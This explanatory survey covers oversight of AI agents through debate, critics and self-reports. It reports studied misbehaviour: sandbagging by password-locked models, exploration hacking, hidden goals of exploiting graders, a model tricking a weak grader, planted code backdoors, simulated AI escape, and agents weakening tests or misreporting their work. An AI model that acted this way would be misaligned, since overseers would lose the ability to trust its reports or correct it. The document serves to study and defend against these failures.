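An argument is ρ-stable if the chance of error in its conclusion is at most ρ × ε whenever the chance of error in each subclaim is at most ε, even if the subclaim errors tend to occur together. The payments in the table assume that ρ is 4.

Suppose the agent supports "this fixes the fault" with 20 overlapping tests, and the conclusion stands unless at least five of them are misleading. Then ρ is 20/5 = 4. If each test has a 5% chance of being misleading, the chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most 4 × 5% = 20%. If the tests also err independently, it is about 0.3%.

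Now suppose the agent gives a chain of 20 steps, all of which must be true. If exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, each still has a 95% chance of being true, but the conclusion is certainly false. Here ρ is 20. The estimator can move from accepting the conclusion to rejecting it by lowering each step's probability by only five percentage points, so the prover gains little by contesting any one of them. In a chain of 1,000 steps, lowering each probability by 0.1 points would be enough.

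Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with d levels of splitting:

- **Completeness.** If the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable, it can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. The theorem allows a small share of questions on which these conditions fail.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy of the prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most its share of correct answers × 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

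With ρ = 4 and one level of splitting, an honest prover can earn 0.0625, while one that answers 80% of questions correctly can earn at most 0.05 plus η. Training can use this difference to reward honesty. The protocol rejects a true claim if the agent has only an unstable argument for it, so instability reduces completeness but not soundness. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem, and the three newer authors found and corrected it.

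The theorem limits the prover's average payoff over many questions, which is a weaker form of soundness than a limit on the chance of accepting any given false claim. The judge may still be unable to tell whether a particular claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if training reaches approximately the best strategies for both sides, the prover will answer most questions correctly. The developer would then have a reason to trust the agent in general, but no guarantee that a particular code change is correct.

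Stability also determines how much work a debate saves. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With 20 subclaims at each of three levels, the full argument has 8,000 final subclaims. If ρ is 4, about 64 debates are needed, but if every subclaim must be true, ρ is 20 and the number is again 8,000. The claim "breaks nothing else" tends to require every subclaim to be true, because one broken function is enough to make it false. Debate therefore saves little work when such a claim is split into ever smaller parts, but it can save a great deal when several independent lines of evidence support the same conclusion.

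Another obstacle is the amount of computing the estimator may need. The theorem allows it to use more than the prover by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This term is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than 10¹⁸ for 20. The bound is therefore worst for arguments with many supporting tests, even though those arguments are more stable. A trained model might estimate well with much less computing, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

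The proof also shows only that a good estimator of limited size exists, not how to train one. It starts with uninformative probabilities, corrects them whenever the prover could distinguish them from the truth, and shows that a limited number of corrections is enough. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can carry out this procedure, and training would have to find a good estimator by other means.

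Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods might combine formal proof with debate. An agent could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where any small mistake invalidates the proof, and debate the claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

### What trained models would still have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would need to show before relying on these methods. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to show that training had taught the models to debate well, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the models stay honest once deployed, and that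 the remaining errors could not add up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind.

Training may never discover the best arguments. A model might deliberately avoid a strong counterargument so that training does not reinforce it, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. A developer could test for this by continuing to train the opponent while keeping the agent fixed. If the agent's reward did not fall much, that would be some evidence that the agent had not been holding back. Buhl and colleagues propose several such tests but say that nobody knows how to obtain a reliable guarantee.

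They also had no evidence that arguments about real research questions are stable, and left that part of the sketch blank. Some true claims may not break down into subclaims. For example, an experienced researcher may be right that a project is promising without being able to give a step-by-step argument. An agent could also defend a false claim by using the same word in different senses in different subclaims. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate has no equivalent check on the prover's subclaims.

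Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. Random mistakes by judges should average out during training, but a debater can learn to exploit a consistent bias. People could not judge every debate, so the plan also uses a model to imitate human judges. The developer would then have to show that the model imitated them accurately and was not helping the debaters.

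Experiments up to May 2025 mostly used simple debates with few levels of splitting, so they revealed little about these assumptions. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still said the central empirical question was how to build their ideas into practical training experiments with language models.

Even if training worked, some errors would remain, so Buhl and colleagues limit their case to settings in which a few bad actions cannot do great harm. The research agent works in an isolated datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and its models continue to train on debates about its actions. If it took 1,000 actions in a session and 0.1% were bad, it would take one bad action on average, which might be acceptable if successful sabotage required 20. A single bad action may be enough for sabotage when an agent changes the code of a live payment system.

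## Do weak judges in fact judge better with an opponent?

The guarantees for debate assume that the judge decides the last step correctly and that both sides argue as well as possible. Experiments have tested debate with real judges and imperfect debaters. Most use a simple form in which the judge reads the whole exchange. They compare the judge's accuracy after debate with its accuracy alone or after consultancy, where one agent argues without an opponent. An opponent helped a great deal in some experiments and not at all in others.

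### Evidence the judge cannot see

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known early result in favour of debate. As in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judges had not read the story each question was about, and the debaters could show them quotations that software marked as genuine. Here the debaters were two copies of a language model. Over three rounds, one argued for the correct answer and the other for a tempting wrong one.

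Human judges chose correctly 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. Language model judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions.

These judges mainly lacked information. A genuine quotation proves that the story contains certain words, and a judge needs little skill to use it. A consultant defending a wrong answer can leave out the passage that would expose the error, while an opponent has an incentive to quote it. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts that human judges got wrong and found that the most common problem in consultancy was the judge failing to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern in the earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues, where consultants often obscured the relevant evidence.

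A developer is in this position when the agent's log is too long to read. If the agent claims that its change breaks nothing else, a second agent that has read the log can quote the entry showing that the export test failed. The developer needs software to confirm that the quoted entry is in the log. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right.

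### Why a persuasive consultant is more dangerous

Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and having another model select the most convincing one. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

A more persuasive consultant can make a judge less accurate. Suppose a consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, and the judge accepts 80% of its correct arguments and rejects 50% of its wrong ones. The judge is then right in (80 + 50)/2 = 65% of cases. If the consultant is more persuasive, so that the judge accepts 95% of its correct arguments but rejects only 15% of its wrong ones, the judge is right in (95 + 15)/2 = 55% of cases. A judge who accepted every argument would be right in 50% of cases, no better than chance.

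When both debaters become more persuasive, the effect on the judge's accuracy depends on which one gains more. In this experiment, the debaters with the correct answer gained more, whereas among consultants, those with the wrong answer gained more. Khan and colleagues suggest that optimisation had more room to improve arguments for wrong answers, because their models had already learned to argue well for correct answers and poorly for wrong ones. They also caution that the models' training had inclined them to be honest, and that debate might work less well with deceptive models.

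### When the judge can see all the work

A developer who has already read the changed code needs help working out whether it is correct, and may not need another quotation from it. That help is harder for an opponent to supply than a quotation. Kenton and colleagues found that debate still beat consultancy when the judge could see the whole problem, but by less than when debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. Whether debate beat a judge answering alone depended on the task. They also note that consultancy was probably easy to beat, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

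In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate against a fairer baseline. In their debates, a proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it, so no model has to defend a position it thinks is wrong. After two rounds of arguments, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy baseline uses the same setup without the critic.

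The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of example grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers used test cases and the puzzles' hidden answers to determine which solutions were correct. They scored the judges by macro-F1, the measure that Yang and colleagues used for FaithDetector. If three-quarters of the solutions were correct, a judge that approved them all would score 75% on accuracy but only about 43% on macro-F1.

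| Task | Debater and judge | Share of problems each solved alone | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | How often the judge checked the work, in consultancy and in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% and 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% and 100% |
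| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% and 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% and 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs, reducing their false acceptance rates by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, while false rejections stayed about the same. Hearing only from the proposer made judges more willing to agree with it, whether or not it was right. In debate, the critic gave judges something specific to check, such as an example grid that did not fit the proposed rule or an input on which the program failed.

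This kind of criticism would help a developer most. If the critic claims that the changed program crashes on an empty file, the developer can run it on an empty file and get the same result whether or not the critic is honest.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is with only the problem and the solution. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

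A critic that is much better than the judge at solving problems is not necessarily better at spotting errors. The share of programming tasks solved differed by 8.7 percentage points between the two gpt-oss models and by 8.5 points between Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, but only the Qwen3.5 pair benefited. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the judge at classifying solutions. In the pair with Qwen3-4B as judge, the critic was better by only 0.7 points.

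All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them. They solved about 60% to 74% of the problems but classified 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. Advocates of debate often rely on this difference, but the experiment shows that it isn't enough to make a critic useful to the judge. If the judge can already check solutions as well as the critic can, the critic has little to add.

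Elasky and colleagues examined judges' written verdicts for signs that the judges had worked through the solution themselves. In the three successful pairs, nearly all the correct verdicts reviewed showed such signs. With gpt-oss as judge, the share of correct verdicts showing them was 82% after consultancy, 31% after debate and 16% when the judge saw only the critic's opening statement. With Qwen3-4B as judge, it was 67% after consultancy, 53% after a full debate and 25% after opening statements alone.

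The critic therefore seems to have discouraged the weaker judges from checking for themselves. Their scores did not fall, perhaps because they relied on a critic about as accurate as they were. A dishonest critic could have done them much more damage.

The experiment cannot show how much each condition matters, because both held in the three successful pairs and both failed in the other two. In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A judge that copied the critic's opinion would have scored about the same, so checking may not have made the judges much more accurate. Checking is valuable because it protects the judge when the critic is wrong or trying to mislead, but the experiment did not include a critic trained to mislead.

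The critics mostly erred by failing to object to wrong solutions. They rarely invented faults in correct ones, especially on the puzzles. A developer should therefore give more weight to a critic's objection than to its approval.

### How much debate is needed

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. In preliminary tests on the programming tasks, judges did less well when a second consultant replaced the critic, so the gain did not come merely from using more computing power.

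This suggests a short procedure in which one agent proposes a change, another criticises it once, and the judge checks the criticism. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing beforehand whether the critic classifies work better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Their finding does not show that longer debates are useless in general, because the judges could see everything from the start and two rounds of argument are very different from a debate that repeatedly splits a huge argument into parts. The results also concern verdicts on finished work, so they do not show what rebuttals might add if developers trained models on the debates.

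How much debate helps depends partly on the judge's instructions. The Qwen3.5-35B judge did better after consultancy with a simpler prompt than with the original one, and debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower number more reliable. The gpt-oss pair still showed no benefit from debate with the simpler prompt, and the researchers did not retest the other three pairs.

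Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. The three successful pairs were the most capable ones, so some other consequence of greater capability could explain the pattern. The two conditions are a plausible explanation for all five results, but they still need to be tested on new models.

### Can debate correct a mistaken belief?

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported an experiment with 507 people divided among five conditions. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Each person chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading an exchange between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

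Among people who read a debate about the question they had to answer, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance. Among people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The comparison favours debate less than it first appears. The debate group started well below 50%, so its members would have improved on average just by guessing at random. The percentages correspond to 53 correct final answers from 92 people after debate and 39 from 80 after consultancy. If the two methods worked equally well, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that people judge much better after debate than after consultancy.

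People were more often right when they were more confident. Across the groups that read a debate on their own question, 61.3% of all final answers were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with the hidden stories. Keeping only the debate judgments made with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. An overseer can therefore reduce errors by accepting only high-confidence judgments, but this leaves more claims undecided.

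Language models gained less from the debates. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models showed no reliable change.

Carro and colleagues also instructed models to start from a true or a false belief. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by 7 and 10 points, and the other commercial models did not change reliably. However, the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

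The models probably knew many of the relevant facts already, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would fit the large gains when the story was hidden from the judge, but the researchers did not vary how much their judges knew, and people differ from language models in many other ways.

### Letting the two sides agree

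In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a method in which the two agents cooperate. Each begins with its own answer. At every turn, the agents try to identify the point their disagreement depends on, and each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange stops when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives its verdict.

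The test used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered only 19.6% of the questions correctly on their own.

| Method | Average accuracy of the judge | With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Two consultants who do not interact | 57.0% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
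| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% | 56.5% | 67.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, question set and agents. But most of the overall advantage came from GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, two separate explanations worked better on average than either form of discussion.

In a further test with the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the method beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges but did about 3 points worse than debate for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues think that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed answer, while strong judges can learn from disagreement.

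The paper's data suggest a simpler explanation for the weak judges' success. The agents reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every question set, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. It hardly acted as a verifier, since it almost always accepted the agreed answer even when that answer was wrong.

A judge that knew which agent to trust in each pair could have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion. Always choosing the initial answer of Claude Sonnet 4 in one pair and Kimi K2 Thinking in the other would have given an average accuracy of 64.6%.

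The study assumes that both agents reason honestly and try to reach the right answer. Under that assumption, it makes sense to let one admit its mistake, and two coding agents could use the method to find out why they disagree about a patch. But the method offers no protection if the agents share a blind spot or agree to mislead the developer. It is a good way to combine two honest opinions, but because its accuracy comes almost entirely from the agents, it is a poor check on one that may be dishonest.

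### Why the experiments disagree

The studies gave their judges different problems and measured improvement against different baselines.

| Study | What the judge lacked | Judges | What the opposing agent could do | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The text of the story | People and language models | Argue for an assigned answer and quote the story | A consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time |
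| Elasky and colleagues | Skill at checking code and puzzles | Language models | Agree or disagree with a solution | A proposer defending its own solution |
| Carro and colleagues | Specialist knowledge, or a correct starting belief | People and language models | Argue for an assigned statement | The judge's own answer before the debate |
| Jiang and colleagues | Expert knowledge and reasoning | Language models | Keep its answer or adopt the other agent's | Debate with fixed positions |

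Whether agents can choose their side may explain some of the disagreement. When the researcher assigns the sides, one agent must defend the wrong answer, so the judge learns nothing from who defends which answer and can benefit only by assessing the arguments. A critic that chooses its side also reveals its opinion, which is useful if the critic is usually right. Two agents that converge on an answer reveal still more of their opinions. These arrangements can raise accuracy even when the judge understands little, but the gain depends on the agents' honesty.

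Debate with assigned sides depends less on that honesty and more on the judge. Jiang and colleagues' weak judges scored only about 49% when two agents argued for fixed answers to expert questions. When the question was about a story hidden from the judge, a judge of modest ability could still do well by comparing quotations. An opponent is most useful to the developer when it can turn a difficult question about the code into evidence the developer can check.

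### What happens as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight would change as the overseen system became more capable. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. They measured skill in each game with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

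Under the Elo formula, the overseer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the agent's rating minus the overseer's. An overseer rated 400 points below the agent in the game itself would win about 9% of the time. A 400-point gap in *general* ability can give a different chance of winning, because general ability may improve attack and defence at different rates.

Engels and colleagues fitted lines to these relationships and used them to estimate success at a general gap of 400 points. They allowed for intermediate overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed.

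| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players in a discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest number, but a judge that picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, so the estimate implies that debate would give almost no useful oversight at this gap. The higher number is not evidence that debate works five times as well as inspecting code.

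The games gave a more hopeful result for debate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges chose better, while the debaters' general ability had little effect on how often they defeated the judge. The debaters argue against each other, so added skill on one side tends to cancel added skill on the other. This suggests that improving the judge may matter more than limiting the debaters, at least when they do not cooperate to deceive it.

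Backdoor Code is closer to the developer's problem. The attacking model had to change a program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong answer on an input the attacker chose. The overseer then inspected the program with all comments removed. As general ability rose, attackers improved faster than overseers. But stronger attackers gained mostly by producing more backdoors that worked, and these were no harder to detect than weaker attackers' working backdoors.

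Even the strongest attackers did not win much more than half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate seems to depend heavily on extending the fitted lines beyond the observed games. The backdoors were also simpler than real attacks, which can involve several files, and the models were only following instructions to deceive. These estimates are a useful warning that oversight may weaken as the gap grows, but they are too uncertain to set a safe limit.

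### When the judge expects the agent to be right

In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know which answer the overseen model prefers. A developer reading an agent's report does know, and probably uses the agent because it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how expecting the agent to be right affects people's judgment. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking hard enough for contrary evidence.

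In their first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They could question a language model that they knew was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Consulting it raised their accuracy from about 56% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting its answer every time.

Half the participants also read arguments from the model for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it made them more accurate when the model was wrong, a comparison the researchers had not planned in advance. Reading both sides also made people move less towards the model's answer.

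A judge who always agrees with the agent will score even better as agents become more reliable, but will still accept all their errors. An opponent is meant to help the judge catch those errors, so researchers need to report false acceptances separately from the overall score.

A second study gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the model's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, that they could investigate to test its answer. This group got 73% of the answers right and the other group 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong.

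Experts reviewed the cases in which the model was wrong and judged that at least one of the questions in its list could probably lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. But often fewer than half the suggestions in a list were useful, and participants had to work out which ones to pursue. A critic that gives a developer six possible problems with a patch may likewise help less than one that supplies a single input on which the patch fails.

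Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more optimistic 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a language model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

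Adding more judges does not necessarily remove a shared bias. When Carro and colleagues reanalysed their human data as votes by small groups, accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% afterwards. It did not rise further when people discussed the debate and answered again. In panels of copies of one language model, discussion pushed judges towards the majority view, and those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The pattern reversed in panels that combined different models and personas. A developer who wants a second opinion on a patch should therefore ask reviewers to reach their verdicts separately, and should not treat copies of the same model as independent reviewers.

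## When can a model's report about itself be trusted?

A reviewer who inspects a patch has to infer whether the agent cheated, but the agent may already have that information. If the developer could rely on its answer to "did you cheat?", they could settle with little effort the claim that is hardest to establish from files and logs.

For the answer to be accurate, the agent has to know what it did and be disposed to say so. The report also has to cover everything the developer asked about, since an agent might admit to a hard-coded answer in one file but leave out the test it weakened in another. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The agent whose routine discarded the database commands could not have reported a fault it hadn't noticed, even if it was honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured models' honesty separately from the accuracy of their beliefs, and found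 that the larger models of the time had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

### Does a model know what it did?

A coding agent can reread its own log, so it can know its logged actions as well as anyone. The harder questions are about its reasons and anything else that leaves no trace in the log. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the "privileged access hypothesis" that a model, when questioned in the right way, can draw on internal information that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour alone.

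Researchers usually test a model's reports about itself by comparing them with another model's reports about it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment by Felix Binder and others in which fine-tuned models predicted features of their own outputs better than a second model could from the same prompt. It also describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for each attribute of the options, then asked how heavily the models had weighted each one. The answers correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for ordinary models, whose answers could draw only on common sense. The fine-tuned models' reports clearly contained some information about the models themselves, but a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. The answers may also have come from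 a fact about the models' preferences that the fine-tuning had stored, rather than from access to how they reached a particular decision.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by different models did, even when those models were stronger. But models are no better at guessing their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than at guessing another model's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar failure when models judge whether sentences are grammatical, and describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed. It also cites experiments from the 1970s in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were shown not to be the causes.

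Even a real advantage in self-prediction could arise without introspection, because models may be best at predicting the models most similar to them, and each model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this objection and concludes that models do model themselves better than others, but that such results do not show any awareness of their own processing.

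Knowing what an agent usually does gives a developer little help in finding out what it did this time. An agent that rarely cheats, and answers from a general picture of itself, would deny cheating even when it had cheated. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that models' statements about themselves are generic, which gives some reason to worry about this. It found no sign that more capable models were better at describing how they would behave across different contexts.

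A verifier can sometimes test an agent's stated reason for its behaviour by removing the supposed cause and checking whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had evidently misled it. Similarly, if a coding agent says it edited a test because the instructions were ambiguous, the developer can clarify the instructions and run the task again several times. This tests what tends to cause the behaviour, but does not establish what caused it in the original run.

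### Correcting lies or building an honest channel

An agent can know the truth and not report it. In December 2025, Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, distinguished two ways training might lead an agent to report what it knows.

The first is to correct the model's dishonesty. Developers find situations in which the model lies, train it to tell the truth there, and hope that the honesty carries over to other situations. The second is to create a separate output channel, a marked space for reports where training rewards only honesty. The assistant's ordinary replies might still mislead, because users and graders reward good news, but training would give the model no incentive to mislead in the channel. Marks took the idea from the private reasoning of models that think before they answer, which often contains admissions that the answer leaves out.

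An honest channel works only if the model, when writing in it, uses everything the assistant knows without the assistant's tendency to conceal things. Marks considered this promising but thought that only the first approach had clear evidence so far.

Most of that evidence came from his own group. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues assembled five settings in which Claude models gave false answers. They counted a false statement as a lie if the model believed it was false, even if the model didn't mean to deceive.

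| Setting | How the model misleads | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | It gives wrong answers when the user hints at a harmful purpose | It answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| Password lock | It solves mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contains a password | It solves them with the password |
| Secret constraint | It denies having received an encrypted instruction | It obeys the instruction |
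| Hidden goal | It denies a trained tendency to exploit flaws in the systems that score it | Some indirect methods draw out statements about the tendency |
| MASK | It lies to suit an assigned role | It answers truthfully without the role |

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on honest answers to unrelated questions. In one training example, an assistant instructed to play down car faults tells a driver that grinding brakes are normal, then admits that this was not honest when the driver asks. The average rate of honest answers across the five settings rose from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that called for honesty raised it to 65%. Training on ordinary code or web text had much less effect, so the improvement was not simply due to the models losing the ability to lie.

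This is an improvement on unfamiliar questions, but 52% is far too low for a developer to rely on an agent's reports about itself. The hidden-goal setting, which most resembles asking an agent about its motives, was among the hardest. Honesty training reached 36% there, and the researchers were unsure how much the model knew about its own goal.

They were less successful with the honest channel, where they trained models to answer truthfully inside special markers. To keep the channel separate from ordinary replies, in some versions they also trained the ordinary assistant to lie or gave the channel its own writing style. No version beat plain honesty training. Models still lied inside the markers about the same things as outside them, and honesty taught inside the markers spread to ordinary replies.

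A simpler method, quoting a conversation back to the model that had produced it and asking whether it contained false statements, worked surprisingly well. Its average AUROC was 0.82, which honesty training and prompting raised to 0.88. Even models trained to tell a particular lie often failed to defend it in a new conversation. It can therefore be useful for a developer to show an agent's report to a fresh copy of the same agent. However, a model can also admit to errors it didn't make. When the researchers had the password-locked model continue its conversations, it conceded that its solution was wrong in 77% of the cases where the solution was wrong and 40% of the cases where it was right, so such a concession less than doubles the odds of an error.

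### Training helps where the model would have lied

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) reported much more striking results in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each answered once correctly and once falsely. After each answer, a user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. They then gave the model long tasks with an objective it was told to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more.

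Before the training, the model denied having a secret objective every time. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted to having one when it did and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't, for an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. When asked for details, it revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task. It pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before, so the training had affected only what it disclosed.

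Li and colleagues got their most informative result by removing half of the training. When they supplied the false answers themselves and trained the model only on the admissions, detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of them. Marks, who had heard of the result before its publication, thought this happened because GPT-4.1 already answered the follow-up questions honestly, so training on them had nothing to correct. The published experiments fit this explanation. Training the model to give false answers, without teaching it to admit them, cut the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. The full method seems to have damaged the model's honesty and then repaired it, and the repair extended well beyond school questions.

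Rewarding a coding agent for admissions it would have made anyway therefore does little to make it more honest. The training examples should come from cases in which it misreports, which are common in ordinary work. A claim to have read files that the agent never opened is a good example to use, because the developer can check it against the log.

Some false reports would make poor training examples. Li and colleagues also trained the model on difficult questions that it always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Most of the benefit disappeared when they taught it to call those answers false, and much of it returned when they taught it to call them true, in line with what it believed. An agent that sincerely reports "All clean" after misreading a filtered log may need to learn to check more carefully, and training it to confess would teach it to say things it does not believe.

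Another limitation is that the model reported what it was instructed to do, whether or not it had done it, while a developer who asks about cheating wants to know what the model did. The model could also read the objectives it was hiding, because they were in its prompt. An agent that had picked up a bad habit in training might be unable to describe it.

### Are confessions more honest or more thorough?

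OpenAI researchers tried something closer to the second approach, called confession training. As the participants in the exchange with Marks describe it, a model in ordinary reinforcement learning tasks also writes a report on how well its answer followed its instructions, and a language model grades that report for accuracy.

Marks doubted that the training had made the model more honest, because the model already confessed well without it. In reports that missed a fault, the researchers found confusion and ambiguity but no deliberate omissions, both before and after the training. He guessed that the training had instead made the model more thorough.

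Boaz Barak and Gabe Wu, two of the researchers who developed the method, replied. Barak agreed that they had chosen their tests to provoke bad behaviour rather than dishonest confessions, and that the untrained model confessed quite well. But he pointed out that the confessions had improved after only light training. The method needs no specially built traps, so developers can apply it across all their training tasks. Barak was cautiously optimistic that an honest channel would emerge at a larger scale.

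Wu responded to the suspicion that the model had merely learned to please its grader by pointing out that the graders in training scored a report's general accuracy, while those in the tests checked whether it mentioned one specific fault. He also described an experiment in which a model learned to trick a weak grader that was supposed to check the number of words in each line. As the model used the trick more often, its confessions came to disclose it almost every time. This is the best evidence on Wu's side, because the model was honest with one grader while training pushed it to deceive another.

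The experiment had no comparison run without confession training, so it is still an open question how accurate confessions would have been without it. Wu expected them to be much less accurate. Marks expected no decline in accuracy, and perhaps an improvement. Barak thought accuracy would stay flat, which would still leave the trained model well ahead.

The answer matters less to a verifier than it may seem, because a thorough report is more likely to mention the second weakened test as well as the first. Wu argued that trying harder to find the right answer is close to honesty for most purposes. The two differ when an agent has something to hide, because a more careful agent could hide it better. Thoroughness can also produce false admissions, and Wu noted that in some tests the trained model confessed slightly more often to things it had not done.

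### Giving the agent an alarm to raise

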